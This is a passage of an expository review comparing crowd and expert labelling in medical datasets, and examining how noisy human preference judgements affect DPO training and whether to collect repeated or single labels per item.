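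The researchers did not take a majority vote. They counted how many workers had chosen each relation and calculated a score between 0 and 1. With v_r for the number who chose relation r, and the sum running over all the options,

$$s_r = \frac{v_r}{\sqrt{\sum_q v_q^2}}.$$

For one sentence about kidney disease, ten workers chose "cause", two chose "symptom" and three other relations got one vote each. The score for "cause" is 10 divided by the square root of 107, or 0.97. Sentences that scored above a cut-off became positive training examples, weighted by their scores, so a sentence that divided the workers counted for less.

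The experts were third-year medical students who had just taken a licensing examination. Each of the 975 sentences used for the comparison had only one student judge, who decided only whether one particular relation was present. The table gives F1 scores.

| | Crowd | One medical student |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for "cause" | 0.907 | 0.844 |
| Labels for "treat" | 0.966 | 0.912 |
| Model trained on "cause" labels | 0.642 | 0.638 |
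| Model trained on "treat" labels | 0.854 | 0.832 |

A model trained on labels from one randomly chosen crowd worker per sentence scored 0.483 for "cause" and 0.811 for "treat". One layperson was thus a poor substitute for the student on "cause", the harder relation, but nearly good enough on "treat". Dumitrache and colleagues found no significant gain in label quality beyond ten workers, and acknowledge that fewer might have been enough.

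For "cause", the two models have almost the same F1 but make different mistakes. Their precision (the share of reported causes that are correct) and recall (the share of causes found) imply that, for every 100 sentences that express a cause, the crowd-trained model misses about 26 and raises 57 false alarms. The student-trained model misses about 40 and raises 29 false alarms, so it makes fewer mistakes in total. The paper reports that the crowd-trained model's slightly higher F1 is statistically significant, but its test compares how many sentences each model gets right, and the student-trained model seems to be ahead on that measure.

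The label scores also depend on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. Where the crowd and the student agreed, the researchers accepted their answer, so mistakes that both made went unnoticed. They settled the disagreements themselves and dropped 47 cases they could not decide. They also used the cut-off at which the crowd agreed best with the students, whose yes-or-no answers could not be adjusted in this way.

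Students tended to report relations that they knew to be true even when the sentence did not state them. For example, a student marked "cause" for a sentence that mentions who first described the relation between haemophilia and a joint disease, because haemophilia does cause that disease. Workers were more easily misled by a relation that the sentence expressed between other terms. In a sentence about antivirals and antibiotics as influenza treatments, some workers marked "treat" although the question was about the relation between the two drugs.

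Fifteen people are unlikely to make the second kind of slip together, so voting removes most of these slips. Voting would probably have helped a panel of students too, and Dumitrache and colleagues say that several experts per sentence would have been better. In their earlier work on 90 sentences, two experts agreed on the relation only 30% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that fifteen laypeople can do about as well as one unchecked medical student. The crowd was also cheaper, at $0.66 for the fifteen workers compared with about $2.00 for the student.

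### Sending hard abstracts to experts

On a harder task, experts did clearly better. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) used clinical trial abstracts in which annotators had to highlight every phrase describing a treatment under study. Here nobody had picked out the terms beforehand, and the abstracts are full of abbreviations.

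Crowd workers had already marked about 4,700 abstracts. The researchers hired five people with advanced medical training to mark some of them again, one person per abstract. They then trained the same kind of model on different mixtures of crowd and expert labels.

| Training labels | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, 1,000 random abstracts | 78.6 | 49.2 | 60.5 |
| Crowd, all abstracts | 82.0 | 54.2 | 65.3 |
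| Experts, 1,000 random abstracts | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.0 |
| Experts, 1,000 hard abstracts | 68.5 | 65.1 | 66.7 |
| Experts on the random 1,000, crowd on the rest | 85.1 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Experts on the hard 1,000, crowd on the rest | 83.6 | 60.7 | 70.3 |

Models trained on a thousand abstracts labelled by experts did better than models trained on nearly five times as many labelled by the crowd. The crowd-trained models were usually right when they marked a phrase, but they missed almost half of the treatments. Yang and colleagues suspect that workers skipped phrases because they did not know enough to recognise them as treatments. If so, the workers all lacked the same knowledge, and adding more workers would not have found many more phrases. The answer key may widen the gap a little, since the medical experts who wrote it may share habits, such as how many words to highlight, with the experts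 who labelled the training data.

To decide which abstracts to send to experts, the researchers defined a sentence as difficult if the workers' markings differed from an expert's. Most sentences had no expert markings, so the researchers used the predictions of a model trained on the other abstracts in their place. They trained a second network to predict difficulty from the wording alone. For treatments, its predictions correlated at 0.60 with the difficulty scores.

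Difficulty in this sense correlated only weakly with disagreement among the workers (0.30 for treatments). An expert who reviewed only the sentences that workers disagreed on would therefore probably miss many of the difficult ones, because workers who all overlook a phrase appear to agree.

Sending the hard abstracts to experts raised F1 by 5 points over using the crowd alone, while sending the same number of random abstracts raised it by 3. With experts marking the 600 hardest abstracts, the model reached an F1 of 68.1, about the same as with 1,000 random ones. Expert marking cost $3,000 for 2,000 abstracts, some of them marked twice, so marking 400 fewer would save several hundred dollars.

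When the researchers kept the crowd's labels but gave the hardest sentences less weight in training, F1 rose from 65.3 to 68.8 without any new expert labels. That is slightly more than the gain from having experts label 1,000 random abstracts. Part of the harm from the crowd's labels thus came from wrong examples, and giving those examples less weight reduced it. Routing raised F1 by 1.6 points more than reweighting did, and the researchers did not report combining the two.

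Yang and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Dumitrache and colleagues because their experts had more training and their task was harder. Both reasons are plausible, but neither study tested them separately. One could do so by having medical students and fully trained physicians mark the same clinical trial abstracts.

### Votes and discussion among eye doctors

Even specialists can miss signs of disease, and taking a vote among them does not always catch what they missed. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that is caused by diabetes and can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs of the eye on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most severe form. An early sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that appears as a small red dot.

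Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,813 usable photographs independently, then discuss every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion.

| | Moderate or worse cases found |
|---|---|
| Single ophthalmologists | 74.9% to 76.4% |
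| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 83.8% |
| Single retina specialists | 74.4% to 82.1% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88.1% |
| Majority of all six | 84.8% |

The retina specialists have an advantage because their own consensus is the answer key. The best of them still missed 18% of the cases when working alone, and their vote missed 25 of 210. After discussion, they changed the vote's grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 of them. False alarms were rare, with every grader correctly clearing at least 97% of the milder or healthy eyes.

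Adding the ophthalmologists to the vote did not help, though this may be partly because of how the researchers resolved ties among six graders. Three independent graders who each find 77% of cases would find about 87% by majority vote. The specialists came close to that, so they seem to share few errors. But they discussed only the images they had disagreed on, so the answer key still contains any mistake that all three made.

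A retina specialist reviewed the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the consensus and gave a likely reason for each.

| Reason | Vote too low | Vote too high |
|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 63 | 6 |
| Artifact or real lesion | 6 | 33 |
| Microaneurysm or haemorrhage | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the lesions | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or something else | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 5 | 5 |

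Graders miss a tiny dot mostly through inattention, so discussion helps, as it did with the yellow taxi in the ImageNet review. Artifacts are a different problem, because dust or a flaw on a camera lens can look like a lesion in many photographs from the same camera. Graders who do not recognise the flaw will repeat the mistake on each of them, and most of these votes were too high.

The official definitions leave grey areas between neighbouring grades, and the specialists agreed on more precise definitions as they went along. Some of the changes came from these new definitions rather than from correcting an oversight. The specialists said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. The ophthalmologists had not taken part in the specialists' discussions, so some of their "errors" were departures from definitions they had never seen.

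### A small adjudicated set for tuning

Having three specialists grade and discuss all of the roughly 1.7 million training photographs would have been far too expensive, so Krause and colleagues trained their model on existing grades. They obtained consensus grades for only 3,737 other photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set. They used these to tune the model, by comparing versions of it and choosing settings such as the image resolution.

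Resolution matters because microaneurysms are so small. One may take up a single pixel or less in the earlier model's 299 by 299 pixel input, but covers about seven pixels at 779 by 779. A developer can see the benefit of higher resolution only if the answer key records the microaneurysms. Higher resolution improved the detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1% when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one.

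For moderate or worse disease, the final model reached an AUC of 0.986, up from 0.942 for the earlier one, and graded about as well as a single specialist. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of the improvement. But they also used more training images, a newer network design and higher resolution, and they did not tune a second model on majority votes for comparison. The pattern for resolution was less clear at this level of disease, where the gain from higher resolution was larger when measured against the majority vote (0.026) than against the consensus (0.018).

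There is still a good case for a small, carefully judged set. An error in one of 1.7 million training labels has little effect by itself, but an error in the tuning set can lead the developer to choose the wrong model. More precise scores also make it easier to tell a real improvement from chance, and Krause and colleagues got narrower confidence intervals with the consensus grades.

### Knowledge on the page

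*Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* (Herderich, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule that fits these results. Laypeople can label what the text states openly, such as a skin condition developing "because of" an infection, but inferring a diagnosis from a list of symptoms may require an expert.

By this rule, the workers who looked for "treat" and "cause" had most of what they needed, because the sentence contained the relation and the researchers had picked out the terms. Workers who read the trial abstracts had to recognise an unfamiliar abbreviation as a drug, often without an explanation on the page. A glossary or a few labelled examples might have supplied some of the missing knowledge. Such aids would help less with photographs of the retina, where telling a lesion from dust takes practice.

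Developers can also give laypeople an easier labelling task. In *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels*, Uramoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had non-medical annotators outline "organ", "tissue", "tool" and "background" in surgical images, while medical annotators distinguished eight classes such as liver and gallbladder. Each annotator labelled a different fifth of the images. With one medical annotator, the better of two models scored 0.696 for overlap between its outlines and the correct ones. Adding three non-medical annotators raised the score to 0.737, while instead adding a second medical annotator raised it to 0.761.

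Labels from three simulated laypeople were therefore less useful than labels from one expert. Labels from real laypeople would probably be even less useful, because the researchers simulated the laypeople by merging classes in the expert labels, which meant they never made a mistake.

Published comparisons may make crowds look better than they are because, as Herderich and colleagues point out, researchers may report crowdsourcing when it works and leave it out when it fails. When the team had crowd workers label online replies to hate speech, the workers' agreement was 0.2 or less on Krippendorff's alpha. The team switched to four psychologists, who agreed more, at 0.42 to 0.50, but still disagreed often.

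Before relying on a crowd, a developer can have an expert label perhaps 100 items and compare those labels with the workers' votes. More workers will help only if the crowd is wrong mainly where its votes are divided. The developer can also use the 100 items to find out which workers are reliable. When Snow and colleagues weighted votes by each worker's record on expert-labelled items, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points on sentence pairs and 3 on the order of events.

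### Physicians and language models

Recent medical studies more often compare physicians with language models than with laypeople. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) deliberately excludes crowd workers because they may lack the knowledge to label specialised data. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) has physicians and nine language models rate the same answers, also without laypeople. Little recent evidence therefore shows how many laypeople it takes to match one physician.

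The word "expert" also covers a wide range. *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics*, a review, found 33 studies that tested models against human labels. Clinicians provided the labels in 22 studies, and "trained nonexperts", who in the review's definition include medical students, provided them in 10. The students whom Dumitrache and colleagues called experts would count as trained nonexperts in this review. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, a medical student and a first-year radiology resident wrote the answer key. They never labelled the same notes, so their agreement is unknown.

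In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4-mini and eight trained annotators checked another model's responses against 3,864 criteria and agreed on 95.4% of them. The paper gives no kappa for this comparison, but kappa would be about 0.74 if both had marked 90% of the criteria as met. The responses all came from one model, so agreement could be lower on another model's mistakes.

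Models trained on automated labels seem to reach a limit quickly. *Using Synthetic Health Care Data to Leverage Large Language Models* trained a smaller model on artificial patient records in which GPT-4 had marked drugs and medical procedures. The model reached an F1 of 0.69 for drugs, close to the 0.73 agreement between human annotators, but only 0.38 for procedures, where the annotators' agreement was 0.48. Training on more than 2,000 texts did not improve the model further. Annotators often disagreed about how many words belong to the name of a procedure, which clearer instructions could partly settle.

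Physicians remain important for checking the answer key. MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can calculate medical risk scores. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians worked out 50 of the benchmark's answers themselves. The original key matched theirs on only 10, and a recomputed key matched on 37. The original key had made recent models look worse than they were, as faulty tests did in the coding benchmarks. Fifty physician answers were enough to expose the problem, but the new key still disagreed with the physicians on 13, so it needs checking too.

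Language models have also made it harder to judge how reliable a crowd's labels are. Herderich and colleagues warn that researchers can no longer be sure whether people on crowd-work platforms write their own answers. If several workers paste the question into the same chatbot, their votes will share its errors. Four laypeople matched an expert in 2008, but the combined votes of four workers may now be no more accurate than one language model's answer.

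## Noisy feedback and model improvement: judge again or judge more

Developers often train a language model by asking people which of two answers to a prompt is better. They may collect more than a hundred thousand of these judgements, and some will be wrong. With a fixed budget, they can have several people judge each pair of answers, or have one person judge each of a larger number of pairs.

### How a wrong preference enters the model

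Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, uses the judgements without any intermediate scoring model. For a prompt x, let y_w be the answer that the judge preferred and y_l the other one. With π for the probabilities of the model in training and π_ref for those of the model it started from, DPO calculates a margin:

$$d = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

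The constant β sets the scale. Training lowers the loss −log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) is the probability that the model assigns to the judge's choice. If the judge chose wrongly, y_w and y_l are swapped, and training makes the worse answer more likely.

Random mistakes partly cancel out. Suppose 90% of careful judges would prefer answer A, and random mistakes reverse 20% of all judgements. Then 74% of the recorded judgements still favour A (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74). With enough such data, the model learns that A is preferred, though the preference looks weaker than it is.

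Systematic mistakes do not cancel out. If judges tend to pick the longer answer even when it is worse, more judgements from the same people will only train the model more strongly to prefer longer answers.

### How often judges disagree

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published error rates for preference data. They range from 19% to 37% for crowd workers, 15% to 41% for automated judges, and 21% to 37% for scoring models trained on human preferences.

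These rates come from different papers and may not all measure the same thing. Preference judgements seldom have a known correct answer, so a researcher may report how often two judges disagree. Two independent judges who are each wrong 11% of the time disagree on about 19% of pairs, and two who are each wrong 24% of the time disagree on about 37%. If the crowd workers' figures are disagreement rates, the workers are wrong considerably less often than that.

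For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers from a collection published by the AI company Anthropic, with two students per pair. The students could also say that neither answer was better. The two students judging a pair gave the same verdict on 59% of the pairs (kappa 0.40) and chose opposite answers on 19%.

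The same students also rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 at another time. A student's ratings matched their own direct comparison in only 60% of cases, so students agreed with themselves about as often as with each other. Some of the mismatch probably comes from ties, since a student may give two answers a 4 and still slightly prefer one.

Few pairs caused strong disagreement in both formats. The overlap was 25%, compared with roughly 10% to 15% expected by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the task format and the choice of annotators than on the pairs. But with two judges per pair, a single slip can make a clear pair look ambiguous, which would also keep the overlap low. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so some students may have been answering different questions. A developer who discards every pair that two people disagree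 on will probably lose many pairs that other judges would find easy.

### Training on deliberately wrong preferences

To measure the damage, Gao and colleagues corrupted preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. They sampled eight answers per prompt from a model with 770 million parameters and paired them at random. A larger model, trained on human preferences, scored the answers, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. They then introduced errors in three ways:

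- They reversed each preference with the same probability.
- They made errors more likely when the two answers had similar scores.
- They added random error to each answer's score, as an inaccurate scoring model would.

Models were trained with DPO at error rates from 5% to 50%. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the larger model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

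When fewer than 30% of the preferences were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons with 45% of the preferences wrong, but fewer than half when the preferences were completely random. The steep fall makes sense because right judgements outnumber wrong ones by 40 percentage points at a 30% error rate, by 20 points at 40%, and by none at 50%.

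At the same error rate, all three kinds of error did similar damage. But none of them was a systematic bias, so the kind of error may still matter in other cases.

Gao and colleagues then tried to limit the damage. Keeping the model closer to its starting point did not help in general, and raising the dropout rate, which randomly switches off more of the network during training, made the results worse. Removing pairs whose two answers had similar scores did help. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, this filter removed over half of the pairs and still raised the win rate when the errors were of the second or third kind. It did not help with purely random reversals, which are just as common among pairs with clearly different scores. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and lowered the win rate.

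The filter had an unrealistic advantage because its confidence values came from the same scores that defined the right answers. A developer has only an estimate of those scores and would probably gain less. The experiments also used small models by current standards and did not include other kinds of model.

### Training methods that allow for errors

If judges reverse a known share ε of preferences at random, a developer can correct the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO:

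$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,L(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

L(y_w, y_l) is the ordinary DPO loss, and L(y_l, y_w) is the loss with the preference reversed. On average, the subtraction removes the effect of reversed preferences in the data. But the divisor shrinks as ε approaches one half, which magnifies chance variation in the data, and at one half the divisor is zero, so the formula is undefined.

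A single error rate for the whole data set is a crude description of how people judge. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate rate for each pair, partly from the length of the answers, because long answers take more effort to read and may cause more mistakes. *PLC-DPO* (2026) also treats some pairs as uninformative, because two equally good answers have no correct order.

*CompassDPO* (2026) reversed 10%, 20% and 30% of the preferences in a safety data set. Every method tested did worse as the reversed share rose. Corrections that assume a single error rate slowed the decline, and the paper's own method, which limits updates that conflict with what the model has already learned, did best.

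Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, report a better result with a method that gives every judgement its own weight w between 0 and 1. If the model gives the judge's choice a probability of p, the method assumes that the judge reports this choice with probability

$$w\,p + (1-w)(1-p).$$

Training starts with ordinary DPO. Judgements that match the model's own ranking then keep a weight of 1, and those that strongly contradict it lose weight. At 0.5 a judgement has no influence, and at 0 it counts as the opposite judgement. With 10% to 30% of preferences reversed, the win rate did not fall as the share grew, and it was higher than for ordinary DPO on the unaltered preferences. The unaltered preferences may already have contained mistakes, which the method could have corrected.

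Even a perfect method could not identify every wrong judgement from one answer per pair. Suppose that 80% of careful judges would prefer A, slips reverse 20% of judgements, and one judge chose B. That choice is equally likely to be a slip or a sincere preference, because 16% of all judgements (0.8 × 0.2) are slips by people who prefer A and 16% (0.2 × 0.8) are sincere choices of B. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that recovering every reversed preference requires pairs on which careful judges would almost all agree, and that the required agreement rises as the data set grows.

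The proof that the method finds the right direction also assumes that the first round of training already points roughly the right way. That assumption may fail if most judges share a bias. The model's predictions would then contradict the few judges who were right, and the method could reverse their answers. The Dawid–Skene method has the same weakness when most judges share an error.

### A thousand judgements

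Suppose that a developer can afford 1,000 judgements from people who are right 70% of the time. In Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, the task is to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. If the true difference in accuracy is Δ and each label is right with probability p, the difference measured on the noisy labels is (2p − 1)Δ on average. With n labelled items, the chance of failing to identify the better classifier is at most

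$$e^{-n(2p-1)^2\Delta^2/2}.$$

The quantity n(2p − 1)² therefore roughly measures how much signal the labels contain, where n is the number of labeled items and p is the probability that a label is right. If each judge is right 70% of the time, one label on each of 1,000 items gives 1,000 × 0.4² = 160. Five judges on each of 200 items produce majority labels that are right 83.7% of the time, which gives 200 × 0.674², or about 91.

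| Judges per item | Items | Accuracy of the label | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 70.0% | 160 |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 413 | 78.4% | 133 |
| Three | 333 | 78.4% | 107 |
| Five | 200 | 83.7% | 91 |
| Nine | 111 | 90.1% | 71 |

These figures assume symmetric random noise, meaning that judges err independently, at the same rate on every item and in both directions. They also assume that additional items are free.

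Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is the best choice for comparing two classifiers once the budget is large enough. They found no exception among the nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and budgets they checked, and they conjecture that the rule holds for any budget. The rule requires yes-or-no labels that are right more than half the time. It applies to ranking classifiers, but not to estimating how accurate one classifier is or to measuring how opinions divide, as in *Forest vs Tree*, where the repeated ratings are the data.

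The rule can fail when judges' errors are biased. Suppose that the better classifier alone is right on 8% of items and the worse one alone on 5%. If judges are right 70% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second, the measured difference is 0.4 × 8 − 0.8 × 5 = −0.8 points. The worse classifier appears to be ahead, and adding singly labelled items makes this wrong result more certain. If each label is instead the majority vote of five judges, the difference becomes about 0.5 points in favour of the better classifier. Voting helps here only because most judges are right on each group. If most are wrong on some items, voting makes those labels worse. This may have happened when the crowd's vote on FIND's abuse classifier increased the bias.

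The same measure gives a rough estimate of how much an expert is worth. An expert who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.8² = 0.64 per judgement, four times the 0.16 from a layperson who is right 70% of the time. If errors are random, it is worth paying the expert up to four times as much per judgement, and more if the laypeople share a bias that the expert lacks.

The budget also matters. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares cheap, weak labels with better, more expensive ones for training classifiers. With one training method and a budget of $65, accuracy was 75% when weak labels cost one cent each and 54% when they cost 50 cents. With $4,097, it was 86% at either price. Cheap labels were therefore most useful when the budget was too small to buy many good ones.

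### When repeated labels pay

The theorem applies to comparing classifiers, not to training them. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees on 12 data sets with simulated judges and found that relabeling the same examples sometimes helped more than labeling new ones and sometimes helped less, even when new examples were free. On a mushroom data set, with 100 starting examples and judges who were 60% accurate, adding labels to the same examples helped more than adding new examples with one label each. With 50 starting examples and judges who were 80% accurate, adding new examples helped more.

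The signal measure would have favoured new examples in both cases. It doesn't account for how easily a model, such as a decision tree, can fit individual wrong labels. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) found that image classifiers also benefited more from repeated labels as the noise increased. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 experiment that found the opposite for fine-tuning language models with realistic amounts of noise, so the results for decision trees may not carry over to preference training.

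The choice between judging items again and judging more items can also depend on what a new item costs. When a new example cost three times as much as a label and judges were 60% accurate, Sheng and colleagues got better models from five labels per example than from one on 11 of 12 data sets, and a tie on the other. By the signal measure, with 70% accurate judges, three labels per item beat one once an item costs about as much as a judgement. A language model can write another pair of answers for very little, so items of preference data usually cost less than that, which favours one label per item. Retinal photographs or long records of an agent's work may cost enough to favour repeated labels.

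*Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes a method that trains a model on all the labels, estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their answers with the model's predictions, and then retrains the model with more weight on reliable workers. This works with one label per item as long as the developer knows who gave each label and every worker has labelled many items.

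In their theory, one label per item is better when workers are at least 82.5% accurate and unlabelled items are free. Workers who are right 70% of the time fall short of that, but single labels also did better in experiments with much less accurate workers. In one simulation with ten classes, about a fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed, so an average label was right 28% of the time, but the method could still identify the reliable workers.

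When the total number of annotations was fixed, single labels also did best on real crowd annotations of photographs from MS-COCO, a collection in which workers mark the objects they see. With all nine annotations per image, the method reached an F1 of 0.451, compared with 0.433 for majority votes. It still fell short of the 0.512 reached by training on the collection's final labels, perhaps because the workers often missed the same objects.

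### Why feature debugging is different

The advice to label once probably reverses for judgements on a model's features. This is an inference from how developers use the judgements, and none of these experiments tested it.

A classifier like the ones in FIND has 30 features. After 30 judgements, a developer with money left can only pay to have the same features judged again. With 1,000 judgements from independent judges who are right 70% of the time, each feature could get 33 votes. The majority verdict would then be wrong for less than one feature on average, compared with nine if each feature were judged once.

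Each verdict in debugging also changes the model directly. If a judge wrongly rejects a core feature, the developer switches it off, and correct verdicts on the other 29 features do not restore it. In preference training, by contrast, thousands of other pairs can outweigh one wrong judgement. Experts are therefore more valuable in debugging, where each verdict needs to be right. One person who is right 90% of the time replaces about nine laypeople who are right 70% of the time when judging a single feature, but only about four when the judgements are training data.

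The reversal depends on the list being short enough to judge completely. ResNet-50 has two million combinations of a class and a feature, which is far too many for that, so showing judges more features is probably more useful than collecting extra votes on the same ones.

### More judges only where the first ones disagree

Many features do not need 33 votes, or even five. Because the reliability of a majority depends on its margin and not on the total number of votes, a developer can keep asking until one answer leads by a fixed number. For 30 features and independent judges who are right 70% of the time, the averages are as follows:

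| Rule | Judgements | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Five judges for every feature | 150 | 4.9 |
| Stop at a lead of two | 103 | 4.7 |
| Nine judges for every feature | 270 | 3.0 |
| Stop at a lead of three | 192 | 2.2 |

Collecting votes until one verdict leads by two gives slightly better verdicts than collecting five votes every time, and it takes about a third fewer judgements. The votes on some features will stay close for a long time, so a developer would also set a maximum number of votes and pass features that reach it to an expert.

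When the judges' accuracy is unknown, Sheng and colleagues estimate how uncertain each majority is from the votes alone. They start by treating every possible share of positive votes as equally likely, then calculate the probability that the true share is on the opposite side of one half from the majority. This probability is 0.31 for a vote of 2 to 1, 0.06 for 3 to 0, and 0.02 for 5 to 0. They collect the next labels for the items where it is highest.

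Choosing the most evenly split items to judge again works badly. If judges are 60% accurate, an item with 600 votes against 400 is practically settled, but it still looks divided and would keep getting new votes. An item with three identical votes looks settled, although those votes are right only 77% of the time.

With 60% accurate judges, models trained on labels spread evenly across items averaged 73.7% accuracy over the 12 data sets. Sending extra labels to items with uncertain votes raised this to 76.4%. Choosing items on which both the votes and the model's own predictions were uncertain raised it to 79.5%. The judges were simulated, their errors were independent, and all items were equally hard, so the gains could be smaller with real judges.

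The savings also depend on how accurate the judges are. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) simulates ten labellers and stops collecting labels for an image once estimated confidence passes a threshold. With a budget of 15,000 labels, its method covered about 50% more images in one setting and 23% more in another.

Stopping rules save the least effort on difficult items and do not correct mistakes that judges share. If only 20% of judges recognise a spurious feature, stopping when one verdict leads by two votes gives the wrong verdict 94% of the time, after an average of 2.9 votes. An ordinary feature that judges assess with 70% accuracy takes an average of 3.4 votes, so the rule collects fewer votes on the feature that most needs checking. An expert should therefore also check some of the features on which the first judges agreed.
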